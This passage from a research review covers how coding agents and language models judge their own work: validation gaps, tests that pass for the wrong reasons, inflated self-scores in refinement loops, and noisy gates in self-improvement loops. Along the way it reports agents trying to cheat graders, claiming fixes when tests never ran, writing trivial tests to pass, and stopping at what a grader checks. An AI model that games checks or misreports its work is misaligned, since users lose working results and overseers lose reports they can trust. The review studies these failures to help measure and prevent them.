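Agents could fix a mistake without understanding it, or notice one and still fail to fix it. In software tasks, they overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed it but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test can expose an error that the agent's reasoning missed, and a passing test can confirm the repair. The tasks also differ in other ways, and the researchers describe their recovery and detection findings as directional because the samples are small. About 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single first mistake.

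This finding is compatible with the BOBA-Bench result that a passing run is weak evidence that the work is correct. Tests help with the errors they expose, and BOBA-Bench counts the errors that remain when the agent submits.

### Why 524 failures had a validation gap but only 21 had it as their main cause

Weak checking can seem universal or rare, depending on how researchers count it. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 large programming tasks, such as building a C compiler or a copy of the chat program Slack. Each run had a time limit of two to ten hours, and no combination solved more than 30% of the tasks.

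GPT-5.5 analysed 746 failed runs from half of the tasks. Desai and colleagues set aside 141 in which the system crashed before the agent started and 79 with too little evidence, which left 526. Each of these received exactly one primary cause:

| Primary cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The submitted program did not work | 219 (41.6%) |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 (31.4%) |
| The agent tried to cheat the grader | 81 (15.4%) |
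| The agent stopped too early | 40 (7.6%) |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 21 (4.0%) |

Separately, the model answered several yes-or-no questions about each run, including whether there was a validation failure. It answered yes to that question for 524 of the 526 runs. Suppose an agent builds a compiler that mishandles one kind of loop and never tests that loop. The primary cause is that the program does not work, but the run also has a validation gap, so it counts toward the 524 and not the 21.

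Neither number measures how many failures better checks would have prevented. The 21 is too low because it excludes any run with another primary cause, and the 524 is too high because almost any agent that submits faulty work has failed to run a test that would have exposed the fault. Knowing whether weak checking distinguishes failures from successes would also require its rate among successful runs, since an agent can succeed without testing its work well. In the 165 runs that ended at the time limit, a better test might have revealed unfinished work without giving the agent time to finish it.

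### What a passed check proves

A test can pass for a reason unrelated to the claim it is supposed to support. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) traced how this happened in real repairs by two small models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2.

In one case, the task was to fix a "flush" command in Django, a web framework. The command should immediately send waiting output to its destination. The official test wrote some text, called the command, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had reached the destination at any point. Qwen's patch made every write trigger a flush but left the command itself doing nothing, so the test passed because of the writes. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the first write and then called the command, no flush arrived. The patch also crashed on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked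 before.

The developers of Django wrote that test, not the agent, so a weak check does not have to be self-made. Other repairs passed the checks that the agent had been told to run and were still wrong:

| Task | What was still wrong |
|---|---|
| Detect changed files | In a constructed sequence of edits, the program missed two changes |
| Correct the sorting of records by their main identifier | Sorting through a related record ignored that record's documented order |
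| Find captured warnings by category | A general request for any warning no longer found one that was there |

The projects' wider sets of existing tests caught the last two errors, so running more of them would have been enough. The flush patch passed all the additional official tests that Gao selected, and only a test of the flush command by itself exposed the patch's error.

Sometimes the check never runs. In another Django task, Devstral's edit stopped the test program from starting properly, so neither of the two requested sets of tests ran, but the agent still reported a fix. A harness can prevent this mistake by treating "did not run" as a separate result from "passed" and "failed".

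A check can also miss damage outside the requested feature. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the task as solved.

Gao chose these cases to explain how such errors arise, so the cases do not show how often current agents make them. But they give a practical way to judge a passing result. It supports the agent's claim only if the test ran on the final version, the requested behaviour produced the pass, and the test conditions match those in the claim. A test of one file change, for example, does not show that a program will detect every later change.

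### Whether shallow graders teach agents to stop early

An agent may write a weak test because it misunderstood the task or because it learned during training that a weak test is enough. Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes agents that wrote down guesses about which tests the grader would run, wrote a few easy tests of their own, and declared the task finished as soon as those passed. They did only what they thought the grader would check and left the rest of the task undone, but they did not alter the grader or copy hidden answers.

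Fu observed this while training agents with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if a grader rewards it. Suppose a task has ten requirements but the grader checks only three. An agent that meets those three and stops gets the full reward. An agent that meets all ten gets no more, and each extra change could break something the grader checks. If each of the seven extra changes has a 1% chance of doing so, the more thorough agent loses its reward in about 7% of runs. Over many tasks, training would favour stopping early, even if the agent never reasons about the grader.

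The evidence supports parts of this explanation. Fu's observations are first-hand but include no numbers. Forcing agents to continue, or training them on better examples, often improved the results, which suggests that the agents could have done more. But this could be true whatever made them stop, and Fu writes that the cause is still unclear.

Fu also describes two experiments. In one, from Google DeepMind, an agent learned to write a test that checked only whether an empty list produced an empty list, and then a program that always returned an empty list. The program passed this test but failed most of the hidden tests. Training can therefore produce weak tests, at least when the same agent writes the test and the program. In the other, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, followed a model through training that had no safety component. The model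 became more inclined to do what it believed the grader wanted, even against the user's wishes. This result concerns attention to graders in general, not early stopping.

Agents may also stop early because they underestimate the task or think their context window is nearly full, as Anthropic reported of some earlier models. To separate these causes from the effect of shallow graders, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a shallow grader and one with a thorough grader, and compare when they stop on new tasks. Neither experiment did this, so it remains unknown how much of the early stopping in today's coding agents comes from shallow graders.

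## Self-scores that rise while quality stays flat

A single model can draft a text, list its faults, rewrite it, score the new version and keep it if the score went up. If the model's scoring has a consistent flaw, this comparison favours rewrites that benefit from the flaw. It still looks like a safeguard, because the original Self-Refine loop replaced each draft without comparing it with the last one.

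### How a scoring error decides which rewrites survive

The model's score for a text is its true quality plus an error:

self-score = true quality + error

A rewrite therefore survives if

change in true quality + change in error > 0

An error that is the same for every text does no harm here because, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, it leaves the ranking unchanged. The trouble comes from errors that differ between texts. In this invented example, a model scores its own translations and gives extra points for smooth wording:

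| Rewrite | Change in true quality | Change in error | Change in self-score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a serious mistake, but reads awkwardly | +3 | −4 | −1 | Reject |
| Reads more smoothly, same meaning | 0 | +2 | +2 | Accept |
| Reads more smoothly, loses a detail | −1 | +3 | +2 | Accept |
| Corrects a small mistake, equally smooth | +1 | 0 | +1 | Accept |

The three accepted rewrites raised the self-score by 5 points without changing the true quality, and the loop rejected the rewrite that would have helped most. Keeping high-scoring rewrites is enough for the model's bias toward smooth wording to produce this result, whether or not the model can identify that bias. A preference for its own style, as seen in one-off comparisons, would have the same effect if each rewrite moved the text closer to that style.

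Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt used the vocabulary that a judge preferred. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

The self-score in such a loop can never fall, because the gate rejects any rewrite that scores lower. Noise in the scoring alone would raise it, since some rewrites score higher by chance. A rising self-score is therefore not evidence of progress without a separate measure of quality.

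### Ten rounds of translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the first close measurement of this effect in *Pride and Prejudice*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini and three open models, all long superseded, on translation, constrained writing and mathematics. Each model wrote feedback on its own output and revised it for up to ten rounds, and the loop kept a revision only if the model's own score improved.

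They used two statistics. The first is the average error:

bias = average of (self-score − true quality)

A positive bias means that the model overrates its work. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so they also measured whether the errors are lopsided. If xᵢ is the error on text i, then

distance skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

Both sums cover every pairing of texts, including each text with itself. The result is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if the model overrates every text by the same amount. Suppose a model overrates one text by 6 points and underrates three others by 2 points each. The bias is zero, but the distance skewness is 1 − 48/72, or 0.33, because the model's one large error is not balanced by an equally large error in the other direction.

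For translation, Xu and colleagues used 100 passages in each of four languages (Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo). They chose these languages because models already translated more widely used ones well and had less room to improve. A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error subtracts 5, down to a minimum of −25. Most of the "true" scores came from BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference version, and the researchers converted BLEURT's scores to the same scale. Such a metric can undervalue a good translation that differs from the reference, so a graduate student also graded 50 Yoruba examples for three of the models.

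| Model | Human score, before → after ten rounds | Model's own score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

GPT-4's scores for its own translations rose by 6.4 points, although the human grader found the translations no better. Its distance skewness rose from 0.45 to 0.69. GPT-3.5's bias grew the least, but only because it had rated its first drafts as almost perfect, so its score had little room to rise. Gemini's two starting scores differ by 8.4 points rather than the published 9.62, but its bias grew by about 8 points or more with either figure. With one grader and 50 examples, the human evaluation could have missed a small improvement, but it is unlikely to have missed one of 6 points.

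The correct translation of one passage describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first wrote of "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", then changed this to "four healthy rats" and finally to "four non-diabetic rats". It also changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated". The revisions still left out the animals' age and still had them developing diabetes instead of recovering from it. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to −10 and then to a perfect 0.

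Quality did improve in constrained writing, where a model had to fit about 30 given words into a short text and a program checked whether they were all there. GPT-3.5 included every word in about 2% of its first drafts and 20% after five rounds, then stopped improving. But its estimate of its success rose much faster than the real rate, so the bias grew here too.

It also grew in mathematics, even when Xu and colleagues replaced the self-score with a vote among ten new solutions from the same model.

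Bias can grow even when a model doesn't rewrite its output. In another test, each of three open models produced several translations of a passage and picked the one it scored highest. Bias rose in all three as the number of translations grew. LLaMA2-7B's bias went from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. Part of this increase probably comes from picking translations that scored too high by chance.

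### What improved, and what reduced the bias

The rewrites did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to a second automatic metric, which fits the idea that the models were rewarding smooth wording. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations in their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. The paraphrases were worse translations, but the models rated them higher.

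Larger models were less prone to the bias. Among three sizes of LLaMA2, the bias levelled off after the fifth round in the largest but kept growing in the two smaller ones. GPT-4 and Gemini were also less biased than GPT-3.5 and the open models.

Accurate outside feedback helped more directly. The researchers replaced the models' self-criticism with comments from InstructScore, a program that compared each draft with the reference translation and gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. All three models' translations then improved from round to round. For the passage about the mice, GPT-4's human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. GPT-4 could translate the sentence almost correctly but had failed to find its own mistakes. The comparison favors outside feedback, however, because InstructScore had access to a correct answer, which an agent on a new task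 usually lacks.

### Essays and a shared history

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used human graders to get the true score. They took 23 human-written college application essays and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise them over five rounds. One copy of the model was the judge, which gave comments and scores out of ten, and another was the author. Three people independently graded every version of each essay with the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions of the same essay.

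Every rewrite in this loop replaced the previous one, whatever its score, so any inflation came from how the model wrote and scored rather than from keeping only high-scoring drafts.

GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. After the rewrites began, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. GPT-4 also overrated its rewrites, but the human scores for its later versions rose.

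A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that received one essay at a time, without the earlier discussion, gave scores close to the human ones. So the model could judge these essays reasonably well, but was less accurate inside the loop.

To find out why, Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could read. When both had the same history, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider with three earlier rounds than with one. When one had three rounds and the other had one, the gap was not statistically significant, even though they had more information in total than when each had one round. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. Each condition had 23 essays, so the study could have missed a smaller gap.

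This supports reviewing work in a new session, although the experiment shows a clear benefit only for GPT-3.5.

### What newer studies have tested

Nobody appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' measurement on current frontier models, recording both a self-score and an independent score for each round. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still cites their 2024 paper for this bias. We therefore don't know whether the bias still grows at a similar rate, though several newer studies cover part of the question.

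In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether quality rises as models revise their answers, but did not record self-scores. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. A model could revise its answer over five turns and decided when to stop.

| Model | All requirements met at first | After revising alone | After feedback on unmet requirements |
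|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |

On average, models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, although even the best model left at least one requirement unmet in more than two thirds of the problems. Telling a model which requirements it missed nearly reveals the answer, so the last column shows that the models could make the corrections, but it doesn't show that ordinary feedback would help as much. Gemini reached 75.8% when given the whole checklist without being told which requirements it had missed, so much of its difficulty was in knowing what a good answer needed.

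DeepSeek-R1's transcripts show one reason later rounds add little. After its first answer, the model wrote far less reasoning and mostly checked whether that answer was consistent instead of trying another approach.

Studies of smaller models and narrower tasks mostly agree. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), repeated self-revision added almost nothing after the first pass. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B became gradually less accurate as it refined its answers, while a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate. On financial questions, every model tested in *FinLFQA* (2025) did worse when it revised using only its own feedback than when it didn't revise at all.

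But revision can bring large gains. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) found that a second attempt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths problems by 25.5 percentage points, even though it made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong. A gate that recognised those cases and kept the first answer would have made the gain larger.

The clearest counter-evidence comes from translation, where Xu and colleagues found no improvement. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models refine literary translations over four rounds, and professional translators graded the results for four of the models. When simply told to improve the text, GPT-5.2 raised its overall score by 5.6 points out of 100. Style and terminology improved by 6.5 points, while accuracy fell by 1.2. The other three models also improved overall, but only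 the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B, became more accurate by this measure. The study used more widely used languages than the 2024 study did, and each revision replaced the last without the model scoring it.

Tan and colleagues also measured how predictable DeepSeek-V3's translations were to the model itself. Refinement made the text more predictable when read alone, but usually less predictable as a translation of the original. A gate that scores familiar, natural wording highly would accept many of these changes. Some of them improve a novel, because style is part of what makes a literary translation good, but they would make a medical leaflet worse.

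In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations it designed, and then kept it, rejected it or declared the work finished. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its drafts and chose to stop in all nine of its runs, while GPT-4o rejected 3.6% and chose to stop in one of nine.

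Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of its distinct words were new each time. In the fiftieth version, GPT-4o reported a "remarkable evolution" in empathy and ethical innovation, but it had kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Dynamic" for "Adaptive".

GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models can be lenient too. GPT-5.1 rejected only 15.8% of its drafts. We can't tell from rejection rates alone which model judged best. Stroganov later compared answers written under successive prompts, but the models themselves were again the judges, so the experiment has no independent measure of quality.

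### Training agents to estimate their progress

Developers could train agents to judge their progress better, but simply asking for an estimate can lower an agent's success rate. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that fits a description. When the agent had to estimate its progress before every action, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 42.8% to 36.3% and a DeepSeek model's from 57.4% to 53.5%. In one run, the agent put its progress at 80% because it mistook an available colour option for one it had already selected.

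The researchers then gave the agents examples of finished runs. The same model had estimated the progress at each step of these runs after learning the outcome. Success rose to 47.3% and 59.6%. When the same examples contained made-up percentages and explanations, success was 45.3% and 57.8%, so part of the benefit came from the examples themselves.

Their training method, RePro, builds on these hindsight estimates:

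1. The agent works on a task and estimates its progress at each step.
2. After learning whether it succeeded, it reviews the run and estimates its progress at each step again.
3. Training rewards it for success, for steps that raised the second set of estimates, and for agreement between the two sets.

On WebShop, RePro raised average success from 67% to 76% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 68% to 80% for one with 3 billion, and from 75% to 80% for one with 7 billion. The comparison models also estimated their progress during training but did not receive the hindsight rewards.

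The known outcome seems to matter. Ma and colleagues also tried using the agent's estimates during the task directly as a reward, which gives the agent an incentive to report more progress. The method helped in four of six settings but lowered the smallest model's average success on household tasks from 78% to 66%.

Better task performance does not prove that the agents learned to judge their progress accurately. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model's estimates averaged 32 points higher in successful runs than in failed ones, while the comparison model's averaged 1 point higher. But the 32-point gap comes from the estimates made in hindsight, when the outcome was already known. The calibration results in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* are better evidence that training can improve self-assessment, because that agent stated its confidence at each step, before the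 run's outcome was known.

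## Keeping the best of several noisy scores

A loop can record false progress even when its score has no bias. Suppose a harness scores each version of an agent's instructions on questions with known answers and keeps a new version only if it scores higher. Each score is right on average, but it varies with which questions are in the set and how the agent answers them that time. A lucky version is more likely to pass, so the gains logged for accepted versions are too large. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

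### How a harmful change passes

For any proposed change,

measured gain = true gain + noise

The noise averages zero across all proposals, but not across the accepted ones, because the gate requires a measured gain above zero. Take a change that lowers the true score by 5 points, and let the noise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The change passes only if the noise exceeds +5 points, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the average noise is

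5 × φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) = 5 × 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 7.6 points

Here φ(1) is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation above its centre, and 1 − Φ(1) is the area under the curve beyond that point. The average logged gain is therefore about 2.6 points for a change that lowers the true score by 5. If an agent proposed 50 such changes and the gate tested each one on new questions, the log would contain about eight improvements totalling 21 points, while the true score would fall by 40.

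Helpful changes also look better in the log than they are, but by a smaller margin. With the same noise, a change worth +5 points passes 84% of the time, and its average recorded gain when it passes is 6.4 points.

The noise shrinks as the number of questions grows. Hu and Tang give its standard deviation as √(v/n), where n is the number of questions and v reflects how often the two versions get different results on the same question. In their experiments, v was between about 0.03 and 0.2. The table uses 0.1, which is roughly the value when exactly one version is right on a tenth of the questions.

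| Items | Standard deviation of the noise | How often a change worth −5 points passes | Average gain in the log when it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 points | 26% | +4.8 points |
| 40 | 5.0 points | 16% | +2.6 points |
| 256 | 2.0 points | 0.6% | +0.6 points |

A small set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the development questions, but their scores on 120 other questions differed by 8.3 points.

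### The best of several candidates

Many loops generate several candidates per cycle and test the best one against the current version. If four candidates are each actually 5 points worse than the current version, and the noise is independent as before, at least one passes about half the time.

Hu and Tang's formula gives the average overstatement for the candidate with the highest score:

E[Δ̂ − Δ] = (1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

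- Δ̂ is that candidate's measured gain over the current version, Δ is its true gain, and E[…] means the average over many repetitions.
- κ is the average of the highest of K random draws from a standard bell curve, where K is the number of candidates. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.
- σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains within one cycle. It combines the spread of their true effects, s, with the noise specific to each candidate, e, so that σ² = s² + e².
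- h² = s²/σ² is the share of the measured variation that is real.
- c is the error that all the candidates share, for example because the current version did unusually badly on these items. It averages zero on new items.

If s is 3 points and e is 4, then σ is 5 and h² is 0.36. The best of four candidates will appear 0.64 × 5 × 1.03 = 3.3 points better than it is, and the best of sixteen will appear 5.7 points better. Using sixteen times as many items would reduce e to 1 point and the overstatement for four candidates to 0.3 points. The formula does not include the requirement that the winner also beat the current version. That requirement makes the overstatement larger when most proposals are harmful.

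Hu and Tang compared this model with real loops, adding that requirement and using estimates from earlier trial runs. For changes accepted in the first cycle, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 items, where the model predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 items, where it predicted 3.8. The predictions were much less accurate for individual tasks, and the model applies only to items that have not influenced an earlier decision.

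### What the loops reported and what they gained

In Hu and Tang's main study, small Qwen models rewrote their instructions for sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 cycles, the model read four of its failures and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The gate kept the best new version if it scored higher than the current one on a fixed selection set. The failures came from a separate pool, so the model could not tailor its rewrites to the selection items. Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before the runs and measured the real gains on 600 held-out items.

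Gating was difficult because most rewrites after the first had not helped in earlier runs. The table shows averages over eight runs per setting, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Final score too high by | Real gain, 256 items | Final score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
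| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points with 16 items, while held-out accuracy stayed flat. The larger set made the reported scores far more accurate on every task, but it clearly improved held-out accuracy only on TREC.

A mirage rate would not show this benefit. Across the four settings, with 16 items, 19 of 69 accepted changes (28%) lowered held-out accuracy, and with 256 items, 49 of 150 (33%) did. But the share of accepted changes that lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points fell from 19% to 11%, so the larger set mainly prevented the more damaging mistakes. Effects much smaller than 1.8 points can't be measured reliably with 600 items.

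The newer Qwen3.5-4B had the same problem when it started from competent instructions. With 16 items, its loops reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts by having a model analyse failures. With 16 validation items, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, when the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 on Banking77, when the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the reported and real gains differed by 3 points or less. The larger set did not increase the real gains, however, because scoring each version on more items left time for only about a tenth as many rewrites. A small selection set therefore makes the reported scores unreliable but does not necessarily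 produce a worse prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) likewise reports a smaller gain on new tasks than on the 24 used for selection. On 500 new tasks, the agent's score rose from 0.702 to 0.781.

Correcting a reported gain takes fewer evaluations than preventing the error. Hu and Tang's check on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop uses for selection. It cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of a few points would require a few hundred items.

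### Stricter gates

Requiring stronger evidence could make a gate less likely to accept bad changes by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a gate that works like a series of bets, one for each item that exactly one of the two versions gets right. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when it loses. The gate accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

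ZayxShawn tested this betting gate on small Qwen models with 40 reused maths problems. The starting instructions contained a harmful sentence, and removing it raised accuracy by 57 to 74 points. A simple gate that kept any change with a better score accepted about three changes per run, 30 to 42% of which did not help, while the betting gate accepted only the real improvement. In runs with no large improvement to find, the simple gate accepted 13 to 21 changes and the betting gate accepted almost none. One model lost 4.9 points under the simple gate, although Hu and Tang found no such decline in their main study.

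An improvement of 57 points is easy to detect. When ZayxShawn made the harmful sentence milder, so that removing it gained only about 18 points, the simple gate achieved the full gain and the betting gate achieved 14 points. The limit of one in twenty applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so if an agent proposes 200 useless changes, up to ten could pass on average.

Hu and Tang found no advantage for stricter gates over complete runs with 16 items:

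- A gate that chose the best candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better.
- A gate calibrated on earlier trial runs ended 2.1 points below it.
- A standard significance test ended 7.4 points below it on TREC for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger one. In 16 runs, the test accepted 3 changes, compared with 41 for keep-if-better.

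The shortfalls for the first two gates are averages over 32 pairs of runs and could be due to chance.

Their formula for the best threshold helps explain why a single strict rule does badly. For a decision on new items, with independent noise, a gate should accept a change only if

measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

Here μ is the average true effect of proposals, s is the spread of those effects, and e is the standard deviation of the noise. If proposals lower the score by 5 points on average and both s and e are 5, the gate should require a measured gain above 5 points. But if they raise it by 5 points on average, as the first rewrite of a crude instruction often does, the threshold is −5, and a measured loss of less than 5 points is not a good reason to reject. A rule strict enough for the later cycles would reject many of the early improvements.

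Calibrated thresholds helped with single decisions on new items. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision using a calibrated threshold raised it by 0.28. The advantage disappeared in complete runs, where every cycle used the same items.

### Using the same items again

An agent that reuses selection items can tailor its changes to them, especially if it can read the ones it got wrong. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a loop used the same 20 questions to propose and select changes. Its score on those questions rose by 24.4 points. On 100 test questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after one round and became a 2.2-point loss by the tenth.

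Selecting changes on the same tasks an agent learned from can inflate its reported score much more than it hurts its actual performance. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), agents that did this scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test. Agents that selected changes on separate tasks scored 67.3% on the test.

An agent may also use the same set to decide when to stop the loop. Kim and Park (2026), in *MAGNET*, describe a research agent that uses one set to analyse errors, choose a model and detect when progress has ended. They warn that the final model could overfit that set and recommend a separate test for the final report.

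Reuse can also make a gate stricter over time. Suppose the current version has a true score of 60% but got 70% by luck. On the same items, an equally good rival with average luck will appear 10 points worse, and a version that is 5 points better will usually lose too. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and it blocks some real improvements as well as some lucky changes.

Several of their results fit this explanation. With 16 items, the inflation that accumulated after the start grew from 7.6 points in the first three cycles to 13.6 in the second half of the run. Changes accepted after an earlier one overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while their model predicts 9.7 for new items. In a small trial on TREC, drawing new items every cycle roughly doubled the number of accepted changes, from 16 to 33 over three runs, but the average real gain was 14.4 points, compared with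 21.3 when items were reused. Three runs are too few to show that reuse is better, but new items alone don't guarantee better results when most proposals are harmful.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a gate called REUSE for reused items. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted a candidate and which one, never the scores or the items. The selection set can then influence later proposals only through the list of past decisions, and the gate makes its test strict enough to cover every list that could have occurred. With eight candidates per round and two acceptances in the first ten rounds, there are 45 × 8² = 2,880 possible lists. To keep the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run below 5%, the gate would then require evidence so strong that a useless change would produce it by luck only about once in a billion tests.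 That takes at least 30 wins without a loss, which is impossible with a 16-item set.

Sun and colleagues tested the gate with 2,000 selection items. In each of 200 rounds, a Qwen model proposed up to eight candidate changes to a program that predicts forest type from map data.

| Gate | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Real gain | Gain overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
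| Keep the best | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Significance test corrected for the number of comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

About one in five changes the simplest gate accepted was useless or harmful, yet its final program was as good as REUSE's. REUSE's advantage was a log in which every accepted change was a real improvement. With so many items, the harmful changes that passed were probably small, and larger gains elsewhere made up for them.

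Reusing a test set does not always cause serious overfitting, at least outside agent loops. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites an analysis of many machine-learning competitions that found little sign of overfitting, even though entrants repeatedly submitted to the same test sets. *VERSE* (2026) takes the common precaution of using three separate sets of tasks, one for proposing changes, one for selecting them and one for reporting the result.

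### Agents that perform differently each time

Hu and Tang studied short answers that hardly changed when a model repeated a task, so most of their noise came from the choice of items. But an agent that works through many steps may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. To measure how much this variation matters, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, tested seven methods that improve an agent's prompts, memories, skills or harness. They used six models in 1,030 independent runs, with more than 2.1 million test attempts.

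The researchers first tested whether selection could find the better of two candidates. The candidates were 100 skills, short documents of advice for the agent. The researchers tried each skill at least eight times on each of 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. They gave each selector the result of only one attempt, or two for the rules used by GEPA and a similar method, SkillOpt-Lite. They used the remaining attempts as the ground truth.

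| Selector | How often it picked the better skill |
|---|---|
| Result of one attempt | 49.7% |
| GEPA's and SkillOpt-Lite's own rules | 48.6% |
| Model judge, one transcript at a time | 45.4% |
| Model judge, comparing two transcripts | 49.0% |
| Model judge, asked to analyse errors first | 46.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, and even a perfectly fair test would do little better with so few attempts. If one skill leads to success 58% of the time and another 50%, a single attempt with each will favour the better skill in 29% of cases and the worse one in 21%, with a tie in the rest. If a coin toss settles the ties, the better skill wins 54% of the time.

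The model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the whole transcript but scored each skill from only one attempt. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the judge's own errors added to the noise, but they did not test a stronger judge in this experiment.

Zeng and colleagues then examined complete runs of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite on Terminal-Bench, with eight runs per method on each of two models. The gains recorded during the runs grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When they tested the same versions again, with eight attempts per task instead of one, the gains ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. Both measurements used the same 18 tasks, so the difference did not come from easier selection tasks. The gates had mostly kept versions that happened to do well on one attempt.

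The agents may also have proposed nothing worth keeping. To check, Zeng and colleagues tested another 100 skills 16 times on each of ten new tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%. Choosing the best skill for each task would have raised it to an estimated 61.8%, whereas luck alone would have raised it to 58.4% if all the skills had been equally good. The 3.4-point gap is evidence that some skills were better than others.

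Zeng and colleagues also point to one skill that reached 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence, because it is again the best of 100 noisy scores. With 160 attempts per skill, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good skills could easily score 8 points above the average by chance.

### Gains large enough to beat the noise

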